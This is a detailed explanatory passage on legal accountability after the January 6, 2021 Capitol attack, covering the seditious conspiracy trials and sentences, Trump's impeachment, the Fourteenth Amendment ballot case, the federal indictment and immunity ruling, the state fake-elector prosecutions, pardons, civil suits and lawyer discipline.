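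In the Proud Boys trial, prosecutors relied on chat messages, the group's movements on January 6 and testimony from two members who had pleaded guilty, including Jeremy Bertino, who had admitted to seditious conspiracy. Jurors also saw "1776 Returns", a plan for occupying government buildings around the Capitol that someone had sent to Tarrio a week before the attack. The plan did not target the Capitol itself, so it was stronger evidence of what Tarrio was willing to consider than of the attack. During the attack he wrote to other leaders, "Make no mistake… we did this."

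Defence lawyers argued that the messages were boasts, that nobody had agreed on a plan and that FBI informants inside the group had not reported one. In May 2023, after a trial of nearly four months, the jury convicted Tarrio and three other leaders of seditious conspiracy. It acquitted Dominic Pezzola, who had smashed the window, of that charge but convicted him of other felonies.

The sentences below are the ones the judges imposed, before Trump's clemency in January 2025 and the cancelling of seditious conspiracy convictions in 2026.

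| Defendant | Group | Jury's verdict on seditious conspiracy | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrique Tarrio | Proud Boys | Guilty | 22 years |
| Ethan Nordean | Proud Boys | Guilty | 18 years |
| Joseph Biggs | Proud Boys | Guilty | 17 years |
| Zachary Rehl | Proud Boys | Guilty | 15 years |
| Dominic Pezzola | Proud Boys | Not guilty | 10 years |
| Stewart Rhodes | Oath Keepers | Guilty | 18 years |
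| Kelly Meggs | Oath Keepers | Guilty | 12 years |
| Roberto Minuta | Oath Keepers | Guilty | 4½ years |
| Joseph Hackett | Oath Keepers | Guilty | 3½ years |
| David Moerschel | Oath Keepers | Guilty | 3 years |
| Edward Vallejo | Oath Keepers | Guilty | 3 years |
| Jessica Watkins | Oath Keepers | Not guilty | 8½ years |
| Kenneth Harrelson | Oath Keepers | Not guilty | 4 years |
| Thomas Caldwell | Oath Keepers (associate) | Not guilty | Time served |

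Tarrio's sentence could exceed the 20-year maximum for seditious conspiracy because the jury had also convicted him of other felonies. The verdict on seditious conspiracy did not reliably predict the length of a sentence. One jury acquitted Watkins of the charge and another convicted Vallejo, but Watkins received nearly three times as long a sentence because she had led members into the building and had been convicted of other felonies.

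### The dispute over fairness

Defendants asked to be tried outside Washington, arguing that they could not get a fair jury in a city where about 92 per cent of voters had chosen Biden and many residents had lived through the attack. Judges refused, reasoning that a vote for Biden did not make someone unable to weigh evidence and that questioning each potential juror would identify those who could not. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington endorsed this approach in the case of Thomas Webster, a former New York police officer who had attacked an officer with a flagpole.

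Trial results partly support the complaint. By December 2023 about 170 people had lost at trial and only two had won full acquittals, according to a New York Times count relayed by NCJA (2024), a criminal justice association. In federal courts as a whole, about one in six defendants who go to trial wins a full acquittal. At least one of the two acquittals also came from a judge rather than a jury. Judge McFadden cleared Matthew Martin of New Mexico, who said police had waved him in. But few federal defendants face this much video of themselves committing the offence, and the seditious conspiracy juries reached different verdicts for different defendants. A few trials in another city would have tested the complaint better than either side's arguments.

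**Pretrial detention.** Most defendants remained free until trial, and most of those in jail faced charges of assaulting police, but Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and other conservatives called the jailed defendants "political prisoners". In March 2021 the appeals court told judges to distinguish people who had attacked officers or broken through barriers from those who had followed them in.

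The complaint about delays is stronger. Nordean and Biggs spent about 21 months in jail before their trial opened, partly because both sides wanted the House committee's transcripts. In October 2021 Judge Royce Lamberth held Washington's jail officials in contempt for failing to hand over medical records that one detainee needed for surgery. The U.S. Marshals Service inspected the city's jail buildings that month and found serious problems in the main jail, but judged the separate building that housed the January 6 detainees to be adequate.

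In arguments over how severely to punish the rioters, the most common comparison was with the riots that accompanied the 2020 racial justice protests. McFadden raised it when he sentenced Doyle, saying prosecutors would have more credibility if they had shown the same concern about rioters in Washington that year. Three days later Chutkan, an Obama appointee, called the comparison a "false equivalency" because the January 6 crowd had tried to stop an elected government from taking office. She gave 45 days in jail to a man who had pleaded guilty to the same misdemeanour as Doyle, although prosecutors had asked only for home confinement. Defendants who had done similar things could therefore receive quite different sentences depending on their judge.

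An Associated Press review in August 2021 found that more than 70 people sentenced in federal court over the 2020 unrest had received an average of about 27 months in prison. That contradicts the claim that the 2020 rioters escaped punishment. Their cases are hard to compare with those from January 6, however, because many of the 2020 defendants had committed arson and prosecutors had dropped other 2020 cases.

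Judges also often imposed shorter sentences than prosecutors requested. Prosecutors asked for 33 years for Tarrio, and Judge Timothy Kelly imposed 22. They asked for 25 for Rhodes, and Judge Amit Mehta imposed 18 after calling him "an ongoing threat and a peril to this country". Reffitt received a little over seven years when prosecutors had wanted 15. In March 2024 the appeals court ruled that trial judges had wrongly lengthened some sentences by treating the electoral count as part of the "administration of justice", and those defendants could ask for new sentences.

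Matthew Perna of Pennsylvania walked through the Capitol without attacking anyone and pleaded guilty to every charge, including the obstruction felony that the Supreme Court later narrowed. He killed himself in February 2022 while awaiting sentencing, and his family blamed the prosecution.

Trump's clemency proclamation of January 20, 2025 went much further than these complaints, calling the prosecutions as a whole "a grave national injustice". When the department cited the proclamation as the reason to drop the Mancuso case, Sullivan wrote that the claim had "no basis in fact". He noted that the department had not identified anything unfair in its treatment of Mancuso or denied that the violence took place.

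## The attempts to hold Donald Trump responsible

Federal prosecutors convicted more than a thousand people over the attack, but no criminal jury has heard the evidence against Trump. Three efforts to hold him responsible failed for different reasons. The House impeached him in 2021, Colorado voters tried to keep him off the ballot in 2023, and a special counsel charged him with four federal crimes that year.

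### The second impeachment

The House impeaches a federal official by a simple majority vote to bring formal charges. The Senate then holds a trial and convicts only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. A conviction removes the official from office. Under Senate precedent, a further vote to disqualify the person from federal office needs only a simple majority.

House Democrats first tried to remove Trump from power through the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, which would have been faster than impeachment. It lets a vice president and most of the cabinet declare a president unable to do the job. On January 12, 2021 the House asked Pence to use it, although he had already written to Pelosi that he would not. The next day, one week after the attack, the House impeached Trump by 232 votes to 197. Ten Republicans voted in favour, including Liz Cheney. The single charge, "incitement of insurrection",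 cited Trump's speech to the crowd, his false claims of fraud and a phone call in which he had pressed Georgia's top election official to "find" enough votes to reverse the state's result.

Trump had a week left in office. Mitch McConnell, then the Republican majority leader, declined to bring the Senate back before January 19. He said the trial could not finish before Trump left, since earlier presidential trials had lasted 83, 37 and 21 days. The House sent the charge to the Senate on January 25. By then Trump had left office and Democrats controlled the Senate.

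The trial opened on February 9. The House members acting as prosecutors showed security footage of how close the crowd had come to the senators who were now judging the case. Trump's lawyers said that the First Amendment protected his speech, that he had told the crowd to be peaceful, and that the Senate could not try someone who had left office. On February 13, the Senate voted 57 to 43 for conviction, ten votes short of the 67 needed. Seven Republicans voted guilty, the most senators ever to vote to convict a president of their own party.

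### Whether the Senate could try a former president

The Constitution provides that "the President" shall be removed from office on conviction. Trump's lawyers argued that by February 2021 he was no longer president and held no office from which the Senate could remove him. Chief Justice John Roberts, who must preside when a president is on trial, did not take part, and Trump's defenders took his absence as support for their view.

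The House prosecutors replied that Trump had been president when the House impeached him, and that the Constitution gives the Senate power to try "all impeachments". They also said that a ban on holding office would be worthless if an official could escape it by resigning. Their main precedent was William Belknap, a secretary of war who resigned in 1876 minutes before the House impeached him for corruption. The Senate voted that it could still try him but acquitted him, largely because many senators doubted that they had that power, so the case supports both sides' arguments. The Congressional Research Service reported in January 2021 that most scholars who had studied the question thought Congress could impeach and try former officials.

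On the first day of the trial, the Senate voted 56 to 44 that it had the power to try Trump after he left office. All 56 later voted guilty, as did Richard Burr of North Carolina, who had voted no but accepted the Senate's decision. The 43 who voted to acquit might not have convicted Trump even if he had still been president, because the objection to the trial let them acquit him without defending what he had done.

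McConnell voted to acquit, then said that Trump was "practically and morally responsible" for the attack and that former presidents could still be prosecuted. Bruce Castor, one of Trump's lawyers, had told senators during the trial that the authorities could arrest Trump now that he was out of office if he had committed a crime.

Three years later Trump's lawyers argued the opposite, that prosecutors could not charge a former president unless the Senate had convicted him first. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Trump v. United States* (2024). It reasoned that under the lawyers' rule, a president who hid his crimes until he left office could never be prosecuted for them.

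### The Constitution's bar on insurrectionists

Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment appeared to offer a way to bar Trump from office without a Senate conviction. Congress wrote it to keep former Confederates out of power. It applies to people who swore to support the Constitution as members of Congress, state legislators, or federal or state officers, and then "engaged in insurrection or rebellion" against it or helped its enemies. They cannot sit in Congress, serve as presidential electors or hold any federal or state office unless Congress lifts the bar by a two-thirds vote of each chamber. The text does not name the presidency or specify who decides whether a person took part in an insurrection.

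A New Mexico judge had already applied Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment in September 2022, when he removed from office Couy Griffin, a county commissioner convicted in federal court of entering the restricted Capitol grounds.

According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Anderson* (2024), four Republican and two unaffiliated voters in Colorado asked a state court in September 2023 to keep Trump off the Republican primary ballot. After a five-day trial, the judge found that he had engaged in insurrection but let him stay on the ballot because she thought section 3 did not cover the presidency. In December the Colorado Supreme Court upheld the finding of insurrection but ruled, four to three, that section 3 did cover the presidency. It ordered the state to leave Trump off the ballot, then put the order on hold so that the U.S. Supreme Court could review it. Maine's secretary of state also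 ruled him ineligible.

On March 4, 2024, the day before Colorado's primary, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously put Trump back on the ballot. The justices held that a state can use section 3 against candidates for its own offices but not against candidates for federal ones. They reasoned that it would be strange for the Fourteenth Amendment, which took power away from the states, to silently let them decide who could be president. They also noted that after 1868, states used section 3 against their own sheriffs and judges, but the Court knew of only one attempt to use it against a would-be federal officeholder, a Georgia congressman-elect in 1868. The House had reviewed that case itself.

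The Court's strongest argument was probably the practical one. States have different standards of proof and different rules of evidence, and some have no procedure for removing an ineligible candidate. The same person could be eligible in one state and barred in another on identical facts, and the list of states barring the candidate could change during the campaign or even after the vote.

Five justices went further and held that section 3 can bar people from federal office only if Congress passes a law to enforce it, and that such a law must be closely tailored to insurrection. Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the case did not raise this question. They pointed out that other constitutional limits, such as the two-term limit on presidents, apply without any further law. They also asked why the Constitution would require a two-thirds vote to lift the bar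 if a simple majority could make it useless by never passing an enforcement law. The majority did not answer this directly. Its strongest reply is that somebody has to decide whom the bar covers, and that in 1869 a senator complained that hundreds of men were holding office in violation of it.

Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the Court should have stopped at the limit on states, but she criticised the tone of the other three, writing that the Court should "turn the national temperature down, not up".

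The justices reversed Colorado's judgment because a state had made it, and they did not say whether Trump had engaged in insurrection. Congress long ago repealed its main law for enforcing section 3. A conviction for the related federal crime of inciting or taking part in an insurrection still bars a person from holding federal office, but prosecutors would have to bring the charge and win.

### The federal indictment

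Attorney General Merrick Garland appointed Jack Smith, a former war-crimes prosecutor, as special counsel on November 18, 2022. Trump had announced three days earlier that he was running for president again. On August 1, 2023 a grand jury in Washington, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges, indicted Trump on four counts:

- conspiracy to defraud the United States, by using deceit to interfere with the counting and certifying of the election
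- conspiracy to obstruct an official proceeding, the electoral count
- obstructing that proceeding and attempting to obstruct it
- conspiracy against rights, in this case citizens' right to vote and have their votes counted

The indictment covered much of the conduct the House committee had described, from the false electors in seven states to the pressure on Pence. It also accused Trump and his unnamed associates of exploiting the riot to delay the count further, but it did not charge Trump with ordering the violence.

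Smith did not charge Trump with insurrection, the one charge that could have barred him from office. In his final report, Smith explained that his office had found no case in which prosecutors had used the insurrection law against someone trying to keep power from inside the government. Omitting the charge simplified the case but meant that Trump could have been convicted on every count and still become president.

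Two of the four counts against Trump relied on the clause that the Supreme Court narrowed in *Fischer* in June 2024. They were more likely to survive than the charges against most rioters, because the false electors had sent Congress false documents.

### The immunity ruling

Trump asked the trial judge, Tanya Chutkan, to throw out the case because the charges concerned his official duties. She refused on December 1, 2023, and a federal appeals court agreed with her in February 2024. Neither court recognised any immunity from prosecution for a former president.

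On July 1, 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that former presidents have some immunity from criminal prosecution. For powers that belong to the president alone, such as granting pardons or dismissing senior officials, the immunity is absolute. For other official acts it is at least presumptive, so prosecutors must show that a charge would not intrude on the executive branch's work. Unofficial acts have no protection. Courts may not consider a president's motives when they decide whether an act was official.

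| What the indictment alleged | What the Court decided |
|---|---|
| Pressing the Justice Department to support the fraud claims | Absolute immunity |
| Pressing Pence to reject or return electoral votes | Presumptive immunity, which prosecutors could try to overcome |
| Pressing state officials and organising false electors | Trial court to decide whether this was official |
| The rally speech and social media posts | Trial court to decide, although most presidential statements would be official |

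The Court also barred prosecutors from using testimony or private records about a president's immune acts to prove a different crime. The government had wanted to use evidence of official acts to show that Trump knew his claims of election fraud were false. Barrett, who joined most of the ruling, disagreed with this part. In a bribery trial, she argued, jurors need to hear about the official favour as well as the money. She also thought organising false electors was plainly private conduct, because a president has no role in how states choose their electors.

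Roberts wrote for the majority that a president who feared prison might avoid decisions the country needed. He warned of an executive branch that "cannibalizes itself" as each new president prosecutes the last one. Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution gives limited immunity to members of Congress but none to presidents, and that Alexander Hamilton had expected former presidents to face ordinary prosecution. The text and early history favour her. Roberts's worry about revenge is reasonable, but the immunity protects only presidents and leaves the officials who investigate them exposed to it.

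### The dismissal and Smith's conclusion

In August 2024 a new grand jury returned a revised indictment with the same four counts. It dropped the allegations about the Justice Department and described more of Trump's conduct as that of a candidate. When Trump won the election on November 5, Chutkan had not decided which of the remaining acts were official.

The Justice Department has long held that the Constitution forbids the prosecution of a sitting president. On November 25, Smith therefore asked Chutkan to dismiss the case, and she did so the same day without prejudice, which in theory allows prosecutors to charge Trump again after he leaves office. But the usual five-year deadline for federal charges had passed for most of this conduct by early 2026. A new case would need a court to find that the deadline had been paused, perhaps because of the dismissal or because Trump was president.

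The department released the first volume of Smith's final report shortly after midnight on January 14, 2025. In a passage quoted by News From The States, Smith called the rule against prosecuting a president "categorical" and said it did not depend on the strength of the evidence. He wrote that if Trump had not been elected, the evidence would have been "sufficient to obtain and sustain a conviction at trial". Trump replied that the voters had spoken, Fortune (2025) reported.

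Smith's conclusion is a prosecutor's opinion of his own case. He was judging the evidence he expected to be admissible, but no court had yet applied the immunity ruling to decide what a jury could hear. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), Smith acknowledged in the report that open legal questions would probably have sent the case back to the Supreme Court. The report also did little to strengthen the public evidence, as Jurecic and Parloff (2025) found very little in it that was new in *Notes on the Smith Report, Vol. 1*.

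A letter released by the Justice Department shows that Garland told Congress he had not overruled any step Smith wanted to take. *Justice Dept. Releases First Volume of Special Counsel Smith's Final Report* (McBrien, 2025) reports that Smith also took responsibility for the decision to charge Trump. Both statements are evidence against the claim that Biden's appointees directed the case, although they cannot establish what people said in private.

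### What has happened to Jack Smith

Smith resigned on January 10, 2025. Nearly every prosecutor and agent who worked with him has since resigned or lost their job, according to The Pulse of NH's *Former special counsel Jack Smith to testify before Senate on Trump investigations*. The Justice Department and the FBI have given many of his office's records to Republicans in Congress.

Republicans object most to Jack Smith's subpoenas for the phone records of Republican lawmakers around January 6. Such records list calls but not what people said. Smith called the subpoenas a "common practice" and said he needed them to understand how far the conspiracy reached. In July 2026 Jim Jordan, chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked the Justice Department to consider charging Smith with misleading Congress in earlier testimony about the records, according to WPTV's *Rep. Jordan refers Jack Smith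 to DOJ for charges* (2026). Smith's lawyers said that he told the truth and that Jordan took his answers out of context. Attorney General Todd Blanche, who had defended Trump in the federal cases, told Congress that month that the department was investigating.

On September 29, 2026, Smith told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he would bring the same charges again on the same facts, regardless of the former president's party. In his *Statement of Jack Smith* (2026), he added that threats of prosecution would not silence him. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-special counsel Smith tells senators he won't 'be silenced'* (2026) reported that Chuck Grassley, the committee's Republican chair, accused Smith's team of "mapping out the Republican apparatus".

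An inquiry into former investigators on the Trump cases had produced no indictments by December 2, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Prosecutor Jack Smith Unveils 'Without Fear or Favor' Trump Tell-All*. Smith's book about the investigations is due in February 2027. The second volume of his report, on the classified documents Trump kept after leaving office, remains blocked. A judge dismissed the documents case in July 2024, ruling that Smith's appointment was unlawful, and the Justice Department dropped its appeal after the election.

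### Did delay decide the outcome?

Many of Trump's critics think he escaped a verdict because everyone moved too slowly. The main dates show how long each stage took. Several of them are listed in Criminal Law Library Blog's *Introduction to Volume one of the Department of Justice Report* and Supreme Court Case Tracker's *Trump v. United States*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 6, 2021 | Attack on the Capitol |
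| January 13, 2021 | House impeaches Trump |
| January 20, 2021 | Trump leaves office |
| February 13, 2021 | Senate acquits him |
| November 18, 2022 | Garland appoints Smith |
| August 1, 2023 | Grand jury indicts Trump |
| December 1, 2023 | Chutkan rejects immunity |
| December 19, 2023 | Colorado Supreme Court bars Trump from the primary ballot |
| December 22, 2023 | U.S. Supreme Court refuses Smith's request to decide immunity at once |
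| February 6, 2024 | Appeals court rejects immunity |
| February 28, 2024 | U.S. Supreme Court agrees to hear the immunity case |
| March 4, 2024 | U.S. Supreme Court restores Trump to the ballot; original date for the federal trial |
| July 1, 2024 | U.S. Supreme Court recognises partial immunity |
| November 5, 2024 | Trump wins the election |
| November 25, 2024 | Chutkan dismisses the case |
| January 14, 2025 | Justice Department releases Smith's report |

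**The Justice Department.** Garland waited more than 22 months after the attack to appoint Smith, who obtained an indictment in less than nine months. The Washington Post reported in June 2023 that senior officials had held back for more than a year from directly investigating Trump and the people around him. The department's defenders say that it started with the rioters, where the evidence was clearest, and worked upwards. They also say that it had to fight in court for the testimony of Trump's advisers and that the House committee kept its transcripts until late 2022. Those reasons explain some of the delay, but Smith's speed suggests that a special counsel appointed in 2021 could have brought the case much sooner. An indictment even one year earlier would have come 27 months before the election instead of 15.

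The trial was on hold from December 2023 until August 2024 while judges considered whether Trump had immunity. The Supreme Court refused Smith's request to take up the question in December 2023 and gave no reason. When it later agreed to hear the case, it took four months to decide it, compared with two months for the Colorado case. The majority described this as "an expedited basis" for a question no court had faced before. That is partly fair, but the Colorado question was also new to the Court.

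The content of the ruling probably delayed the trial as much as the wait for it did. Rick Hasen, an election law professor, said in Dawn's *US Supreme Court rules Trump has immunity for official, not private acts* that such a fact-heavy test would "surely push this case past the election". Just Security also thought that the ruling had made an earlier trial unworkable. Trump could appeal Chutkan's decisions on immunity before any trial began, so even the same ruling in March might have left too little time. Trump's lawyers also wanted delay and had asked for a trial date in April 2026.

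Delay mattered less in the Senate, which reached its verdict 38 days after the attack. The two weeks between the impeachment and the end of January did allow Trump's supporters to argue that the Senate could not try a former president. But ten more guilty votes, followed by a simple majority for disqualification, would have kept Trump out of the 2024 election whatever prosecutors did. No later court case could have done so as directly, because the Constitution does not stop a convicted criminal from becoming president.

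Trump and many Republicans say the 2024 election settled the matter. Voters had seen the attack on television, the committee's hearings and the indictment, and they chose him anyway. He also won despite a New York jury convicting him in May 2024 of 34 felonies in a case about concealed payments, so it is doubtful that another conviction would have changed many minds.

A trial about January 6 would not have needed to change many votes to change the result of the 2024 election. Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent, would have won if she had carried Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania. Trump won each by less than two percentage points, and the three together by about 230,000 votes. Nobody can know whether a trial would have moved half that number of people from Trump to Harris. The election did not decide whether Trump was guilty. The case ended because the Justice Department does not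 prosecute sitting presidents, and that rule would have applied even if every voter had believed the charges.

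## State prosecutions, civil suits and discipline of lawyers

Trump's return to office ended the federal case against him and let him pardon anyone else federal prosecutors might still have charged. A president has no such power over state prosecutors, private plaintiffs or the courts that license lawyers. Several of Trump's lawyers have lost their licences, but most of the state prosecutions have collapsed, which suggests that presidential power was not the only reason accountability failed.

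### The fake elector plan

The state cases concern the "fake electors", the Republicans who signed papers on December 14, 2020 claiming that Trump had won seven states that Biden had carried: Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Trump's lawyers wanted the papers to give Pence a reason to refuse Biden's votes. Kenneth Chesebro, who first proposed the plan, wrote in a memo that the Supreme Court would "likely" reject his strategy, according to The New Republic's *It Never Ends*.

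The people who signed elector certificates for Trump in states he lost say they were keeping his options open in case he won a lawsuit. The Las Vegas television station KTNV noted in *Nevada's 'fake electors' case is dismissed again. What comes next?* that the Pennsylvania and New Mexico certificates included that condition. Prosecutors brought charges only in the other five states.

| State | Charged | Defendants | Position in late 2026 | Main reason |
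|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | July 2023 | 16 electors | Dismissed | Too little evidence of intent |
| Georgia | August 2023 | 19, including Trump | Dropped | Prosecutor disqualified; Trump in office |
| Nevada | December 2023 | 6 electors | Dismissed; state plans appeal | Too little evidence of intent; flawed grand jury hearing |
| Arizona | April 2024 | 18 electors, lawyers and aides | Dismissed; state plans new charges | Flawed grand jury hearing |
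| Wisconsin | June 2024 | 3 organisers | Heading for trial | Judges have rejected the challenges so far |

### Georgia

Fani Willis, the district attorney for Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, was the only state prosecutor to charge Trump over the 2020 election. She used Georgia's racketeering law, which lets prosecutors treat separate acts as the work of one criminal enterprise. The acts she listed included Trump's phone call to the state's top election official and a breach of voting equipment in a rural county. She charged only three of the 16 fake electors, and at least eight others had accepted immunity, according to The Messenger's *All of the Fake Trump Elector Investigations*. By the end of October 2023, four defendants, including Chesebro, had pleaded guilty and received five or six years' probation.

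Willis had been in a romantic relationship with a lawyer she had hired to run the case, and in December 2024 an appeals court removed her from it. Pete Skandalakis, who led the state's council of prosecutors, could not find anyone else to take the case, so he took it himself and dropped it on November 26, 2025. He argued that no court could try Trump before 2029, that trying the other defendants without him made little sense, and that the federal government was the right body to prosecute a plan conceived in Washington. Federal prosecutors, however, had dropped their own case a year earlier.

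### Michigan and Nevada

In Michigan, Attorney General Dana Nessel charged each signer with eight felonies, the most serious carrying up to 14 years in prison. She dropped the charges against one signer who agreed to cooperate. In September 2025 Judge Kristen Simmons dismissed the charges against the others before trial because she thought prosecutors had not shown that the signers meant to deceive anyone.

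Judge Mary Kay Holthus dismissed the Nevada case in June 2024 because she thought Las Vegas was the wrong place to bring it. Attorney General Aaron Ford filed it again in Carson City, then returned to Las Vegas after the state's supreme court decided that Holthus had been wrong about the location. On August 13, 2026, she dismissed it again, this time on the evidence. She wrote that the signers had announced what they were doing and why, and that this openness "weighs against a reasonable inference that they acted with fraudulent intent", according to KUNC's *Judge drops Nevada case against electors accused of forging certificate* (2026).

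Holthus also faulted how prosecutors had presented the case to the grand jury. Jurors heard that Trump had run out of legal options in Nevada on December 8, although he still had 90 days to appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court. They saw an edited video of the signing ceremony. They did not learn that a campaign official had asked whether Nevada's papers should carry the same condition as Pennsylvania's, or that a superior had dismissed the idea with an obscenity. The exchange helps the signers because it suggests that the campaign chose the wording.

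Her reasoning is fair to six people who had themselves filmed at a table decorated with bunting. Her point that officials never accepted the papers is less convincing, since a failed deception is still a deception. The signers also mailed the papers to the Senate and the National Archives, which a purely theatrical protest did not require. Ford said he would appeal, but his term ends in January 2027, so his successor will have to decide whether to continue.

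### Arizona

Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, charged 11 electors, five lawyers and two former Trump aides. The defendants argued that the 1887 electoral count statute, which Congress did not change until 2022, allowed for more than one set of electoral votes from a state. In 2025 a judge sent the case back to the grand jury because prosecutors had not shown jurors the statute's text. The statute's rules for how Congress should handle rival electoral documents did not amount to permission to sign them, but jurors needed to see the text to decide whether the documents were fraudulent.

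Mayes appealed and lost in June 2026. A day before the deadline for starting again with a new grand jury, she chose to drop the charges and seek a new indictment later (Los Angeles Times, *Arizona prosecutors dismissing fake elector case but vow to seek new indictment*, 2026). In August a judge dismissed the case but left her free to refile it (Howard Fischer, *Arizona's fake electors case dropped*, 2026).

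Warren Petersen, Mayes's Republican opponent in that November's election, had promised to end the case, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Kris Mayes projected to win second term as Arizona AG*. Presidential pardons do not cover state charges, but Petersen could have ended the prosecution as attorney general. Mayes won and still plans to refile, according to KNAU's *Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes wins reelection, Associated Press calls race* (2026). Arizona generally allows seven years to charge a felony, so she may have until about the end of 2027.

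### Wisconsin

Attorney General Josh Kaul charged none of Wisconsin's ten signers, but he charged Chesebro, the campaign lawyer Jim Troupis and the campaign aide Mike Roman with 11 counts of felony forgery, each punishable by up to six years in prison. Prosecutors say the three men lied to the signers about how the campaign would use their papers. Most of the ten told investigators they had not expected the papers to be sent to Congress unless a court ruled in Trump's favour, according to CBS News' *Trump's 2020 Wisconsin campaign attorney, 2 aides plead not guilty*. The signers' good faith therefore helps Kaul, although it defeated the prosecutors in Michigan and Nevada.

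In April 2026 the Wisconsin Supreme Court refused to consider Troupis's complaint that the first trial judge had committed misconduct by letting a retired judge write one of his opinions. Urban Milwaukee's *No Recusal, No Misconduct Review In Wisconsin False Elector Forgery Case* (2026) reported that two justices whom Troupis accused of bias had declined to step aside. The three defendants pleaded not guilty in June. Troupis and Roman want to move the trial from Dane County, which Trump lost by nearly 53 points in 2020, to a neighbouring county that he won by 15.

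### The pardons of November 2025

On November 7, 2025, Trump signed a proclamation pardoning 77 people for their part in the fake elector plan and other efforts to contest the 2020 result. They included Chesebro, Troupis, Roman, Eastman, Rudy Giuliani and Mark Meadows, but the text excluded Trump himself. None of the 77 faced federal charges over the plan, so the immediate effect was mostly symbolic, but the pardons prevent a later administration from bringing federal charges for the conduct they cover.

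A president can pardon only federal offences, so the proclamation left the state charges in place. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2019 that a state and the federal government can each prosecute the same act. Troupis and Roman still argue that the pardon should end one of their 11 counts, because they say casting electoral votes is a federal process in which states cannot prosecute anyone. If they were right, they would not need a pardon, since the state would have had no power to bring that count. In 1890 the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to punish a man for voting illegally for presidential electors, and it wrote that electors are not federal officers. That precedent makes their argument hard to win, and the other ten counts would remain even if they won.

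### The damages suits against Trump

Two days after the attack, Representative Bennie Thompson and the president of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, asked the lawyer Joseph Sellers about suing Trump personally. Sellers found a rarely used statute from the 1860s that forbids conspiring to use force or threats to stop federal officials from doing their duties. He described the case in an interview with Tao (2026), in *The Rule of Law*. Thompson left the suit when he became chair of the House committee, but other Democratic members of Congress continued it. Capitol Police officers also sued, and Judge Amit Mehta hears all the suits together.

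A 1982 Supreme Court decision protects presidents from liability for damages over acts within the "outer perimeter" of their official duties. This civil immunity is separate from the criminal immunity the Court recognised in 2024. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in February 2022 that civil immunity did not cover the claims against Trump. An appeals court agreed in December 2023, reasoning that a president campaigning for re-election acts as a private candidate.

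On March 31, 2026, with more evidence before him, Mehta again ruled that Trump's rally speech was not an official act. He relied partly on Trump's phone call to Georgia's top election official, which he thought showed Trump acting as a candidate. He also cited testimony by Cassidy Hutchinson, the White House aide, that Trump had wanted the metal detectors removed because the armed people in the crowd were "not here to hurt me". Trump disputes her account, but Mehta wrote that, if true, it supports the inference that Trump meant the speech as a call for imminent violence, which the First Amendment does not protect. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump isn't immune from civil claims* (2026) reported that the ruling did shield Trump's Rose Garden remarks during the riot and his dealings with the Justice Department.

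A presidential pardon cannot end a private lawsuit, but Trump's Justice Department asked Mehta to make the United States the defendant in Trump's place. That would have ended the case, according to Law&Crime's *Trump can be sued for 'inciting words' during Jan. 6, judge says*, but Mehta kept Trump as the defendant.

In June, Trump won a delay while he appealed (Hoffman, 2026, *Trump, Eyeing Supreme Court Appeal, Wins Delay in Ruling*). The next month Mehta also let the appeals court review his decision to shield a tweet Trump had sent as rioters stormed the building, according to Raw Story's *Trump immunity in question after judge finds tweet 'poured gasoline'* (2026). In September the Justice Department told the appeals court that Trump was carrying out one of his office's "most important functions" when he urged the crowd towards the Capitol, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Trump's Jan.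 6 Speech Was An Official Act*. Any trial will have to wait for that court, and probably for the Supreme Court after it. The plaintiffs' claims are still pending after more than five years, and they have won no money from Trump.

### Two settlements

Ruby Freeman and her daughter Shaye Moss counted ballots in Atlanta. Giuliani, Trump's personal lawyer, falsely accused them of election fraud, and strangers threatened them. When they sued, he failed to hand over evidence, so a judge found him liable without a trial. In December 2023 a jury awarded the women about $148 million, and he filed for bankruptcy within a week. A judge dismissed the bankruptcy case in July 2024, partly because Giuliani had not been open about his finances, and the women began to pursue his property.

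Giuliani and the women settled in January 2025. He kept his homes and belongings, paid an undisclosed sum and promised not to repeat the accusations. He had listed assets of no more than $10 million when he filed for bankruptcy, so he probably paid a small part of the award. No court overturned the verdict.

Wisconsin's ten fake electors settled a civil suit in December 2023. They acknowledged that Biden had won and promised not to serve as electors in 2024 or in any other election with Trump on the ballot. The promise still binds them but now has little practical effect, because Trump cannot be elected a third time.

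### The lawyers' licences

State courts license lawyers and can suspend or disbar them without a jury. The question is often whether a lawyer lied to a court or the public, which is easier to prove than a criminal plan. New York suspended Giuliani in June 2021, less than six months after the attack, for false statements about the election. It disbarred him in July 2024, and the District of Columbia did the same that September.

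Eastman's case took longer. A California disciplinary judge recommended disbarring him in March 2024, and the state's supreme court ordered it in April 2026, according to the liberal blog Crooks and Liars' *It's A Good Time Not To Be A Fake Elector Schemer* (2026). New York disbarred Chesebro in June 2025 because of his guilty plea in Georgia. Five months later, Skandalakis dropped the Georgia case against everyone who had refused to plead guilty.

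Jeffrey Clark's case is less settled. As a Justice Department official in December 2020, he drafted a letter telling Georgia's leaders that the department had serious concerns about their election. His superiors refused to sign it, and the letter was never sent. A hearing committee in Washington recommended suspending him for two years, but in July 2025 the disciplinary board above it recommended disbarment. The District's highest court makes the final decision. Clark argues that the bar has no right to punish him for an unsent draft. This is a better defence than the other three had, since they had made their claims in public or in court filings.

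Trump's pardons named all four men but did not affect their licences. A disbarred lawyer can usually apply for readmission after some years, and the courts decide whether to grant it.

### Couy Griffin's removal

Griffin, the New Mexico county commissioner, lost his seat after three residents sued under a state law that lets private citizens challenge an official's right to hold office. Judge Francis Mathew heard the case without a jury in August 2022. He found that the attack was an insurrection and that Griffin had taken part by encouraging the crowd, although Griffin had not fought anyone or entered the building. He barred Griffin from state and federal office for life.

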